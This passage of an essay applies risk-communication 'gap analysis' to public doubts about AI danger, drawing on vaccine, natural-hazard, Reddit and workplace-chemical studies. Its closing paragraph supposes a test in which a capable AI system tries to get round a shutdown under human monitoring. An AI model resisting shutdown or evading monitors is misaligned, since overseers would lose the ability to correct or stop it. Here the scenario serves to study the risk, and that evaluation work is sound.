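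Endorsing a false belief about the danger is therefore probably a more serious mistake than wrongly correcting a belief about the speakers, though the second is probably more common. A team can usually avoid both by writing that companies do gain from making their products sound powerful, and then reporting what researchers with no shares in those companies think and why. Ordinary gap analysis usually drops the remark instead, so the leaflet doesn't mention a suspicion that 26% of Americans expressed in the *Politico* poll.

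The case of the Cumbrian farmers may be weak evidence that facts about a danger don't remove distrust. Many kept blaming Sellafield however often they heard the explanation based on the isotope ratio, but that explanation was only about half right, and they might have accepted a correct one.

A vaccine experiment avoids this problem. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to one of four official messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine or to a control group. A text explaining that there was no evidence linking the vaccine to autism reduced belief in the link. But none of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child, and the autism text made those with the least favourable view of vaccines less willing. Later researchers have seldom found corrections backfiring in this way,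 so the fall in willingness may not be reliable. The messages' failure to increase willingness fits the suspicion that the reason people give for a doubt is often not what sustains it. The study measured general attitudes to vaccines, not distrust of officials, so its evidence about distrust is indirect.

*Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) gives a reason to expect the problem to be worse for AI. Drawing on earlier research, it argues that what people already think of a communicator can override the message, particularly when uncertainty is high. No experiment seems to have tested whether evidence about the speakers is a better answer to "they say it to sell it" than evidence about AI, though one would be cheap to run.

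### Three changes to the method

The project behind the 2024 paper on natural hazards shows how researchers could code beliefs about speakers separately. The team interviewed 31 people in New Zealand, about a third of them scientists and a third lay people, and asked where uncertainty in the science comes from. Participants wrote their answers on sticky notes, grouped them and drew links between the groups. In an earlier analysis of the interviews, one of the team's main categories was "the actors", which covered scientists, the media and other communicators. Funding, governance and trust appeared as influences on the other categories.

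The study did not use an expert diagram to decide which answers were relevant, so a remark about who pays for research counted as data. It was small, and it aimed to compare people's views, not correct them. A gap analysis of AI would need a second diagram showing who makes which claims, what they gain and how their earlier claims turned out. A coder could then mark beliefs about the people making the claims as right or wrong, like any other beliefs.

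Interviews can give reason to revise the expert model. The founders of gap analysis illustrated this with the risk of falling downstairs, an example that Gibson and colleagues reproduce. An architect would think of the lighting, the carpet and the height of the steps, but the person who lives in the house may know that the cat sleeps on the stairs.

Gibson and colleagues followed this advice when they studied what people in three villages in Devon and Cornwall thought lay under the ground. They drew one diagram from interviews with geologists and residents, and marked the factors that only residents had raised, including water and flooding. They then used both groups' ideas to write a questionnaire in the residents' own language. But they still graded the answers against the geologists' views, which shows that a team can include lay beliefs in its diagram without treating any of them as knowledge.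 They describe the belief in underground rivers as a misconception, although 78.9% of those who answered agreed that water naturally forms channels to flow through rock. When they asked whether water cannot flow through solid rock, many people added a note that it depends on the rock, which seems a better answer than the questionnaire allowed for.

Rowe and colleagues built a list of AI harms from Reddit posts alone, without starting from any expert list, then compared it with the 24 risks in a list compiled at MIT. Their list fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the centralisation of power. Users also described harms that the MIT list lacked, such as pay algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly, the burden on staff when an employer adopts AI too early, and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Complaints about salesmanship have their own subcategory,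 "Misleading AI Capabilities and Vendor Hype", one of 47 in the list.

The comparison in both directions is worth copying, but the Reddit data would be a poor guide to doubts about AI catastrophe. Rowe and colleagues kept only posts that described harm or distress, so people who think AI is harmless would rarely appear. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the public. In a check on 100 posts, about 30% of those the software had selected were not about AI harm.

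Older studies of workplace chemicals suggest two easier improvements. Cox, Niewöhner and colleagues (2003) compared experts' diagrams with the beliefs of people who used a dry-cleaning solvent and a solder flux, and looked for sound beliefs to reinforce as well as errors to correct. An AI leaflet could do the same by telling readers who distrust company assurances that independent evaluators have also found weaknesses in those assurances. *Workers understanding of chemical risks electroplating case study* describes a project that interviewed 21 chromium platers, surveyed 84, then gave the experts a questionnaire too and held a workshop on the findings. A team that questions its experts learns how far they agree before using them as a benchmark.

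Gap analyses should publish their disputed entries. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, a survey of 960 Americans. They wrote 24 short scenarios based on reported incidents, each meant to illustrate one kind of failure, and asked eight experts to identify it. After the experts answered, the researchers moved two scenarios to a different category and noted other plausible answers for four more. The paper's main table shows all six changes.

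A quarter of the benchmark changed when specialists reviewed it, even though it described kinds of failures that had already happened, so a model of AI catastrophe would probably change more. After that review, Li and colleagues could fairly speak of gaps in public awareness. Their participants were widely aware of failures that show up in an AI system's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data.

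The natural hazards paper notes that admitting uncertainty can build trust but can also give people an excuse to dismiss the whole message. If a leaflet says "specialists disagree about whether we could switch it off", some readers will stop there. Leaving the disagreement out would be riskier, because readers can find it online in a few minutes.

### Does this make every belief immune to correction?

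A critic could say that a doubter can always escape these five verdicts by calling their belief about AI contested, a matter of values, or a remark about the speakers.

The table doesn't support this, since two of the seven doubts remain errors and a third draws a conclusion that the team should challenge. Beliefs about speakers can also be wrong. For example, the claim that Jacob Coxon warned about AI to raise the value of his Anthropic shares is false, because he left without any. "Outside the model" means only that the diagram of AI doesn't contain the answer.

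A difference in values can't be corrected as a factual error, but it also isn't a view about how dangerous AI is. If someone says other problems matter more because AI will never be able to do much, that reason is a factual claim and can be corrected if it is wrong.

The "contested" verdict is the most open to abuse. A company that benefits from public calm could pay to keep a claim looking contested, as the tobacco companies did, and so could a campaign that benefits from alarm. Requiring unanimity before calling a claim settled would let the most stubborn dissenter block that verdict. A team can instead ask whether the dissenters answer the evidence, and whether they would still dissent if nobody paid them. Both questions take judgement, and two honest teams may answer them differently.

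Writing down what would settle each contested entry, next to the entry itself, also helps. For "we can switch it off", this might be a test in which a capable system tries to get round a shutdown while people monitor it, with sceptics helping to set the conditions. If systems kept succeeding, the doubt would become an error, and the team could say so in its next leaflet. If monitors caught every attempt for years, even as the systems grew stronger, the team would have to consider correcting the people who say that nobody can stop AI.
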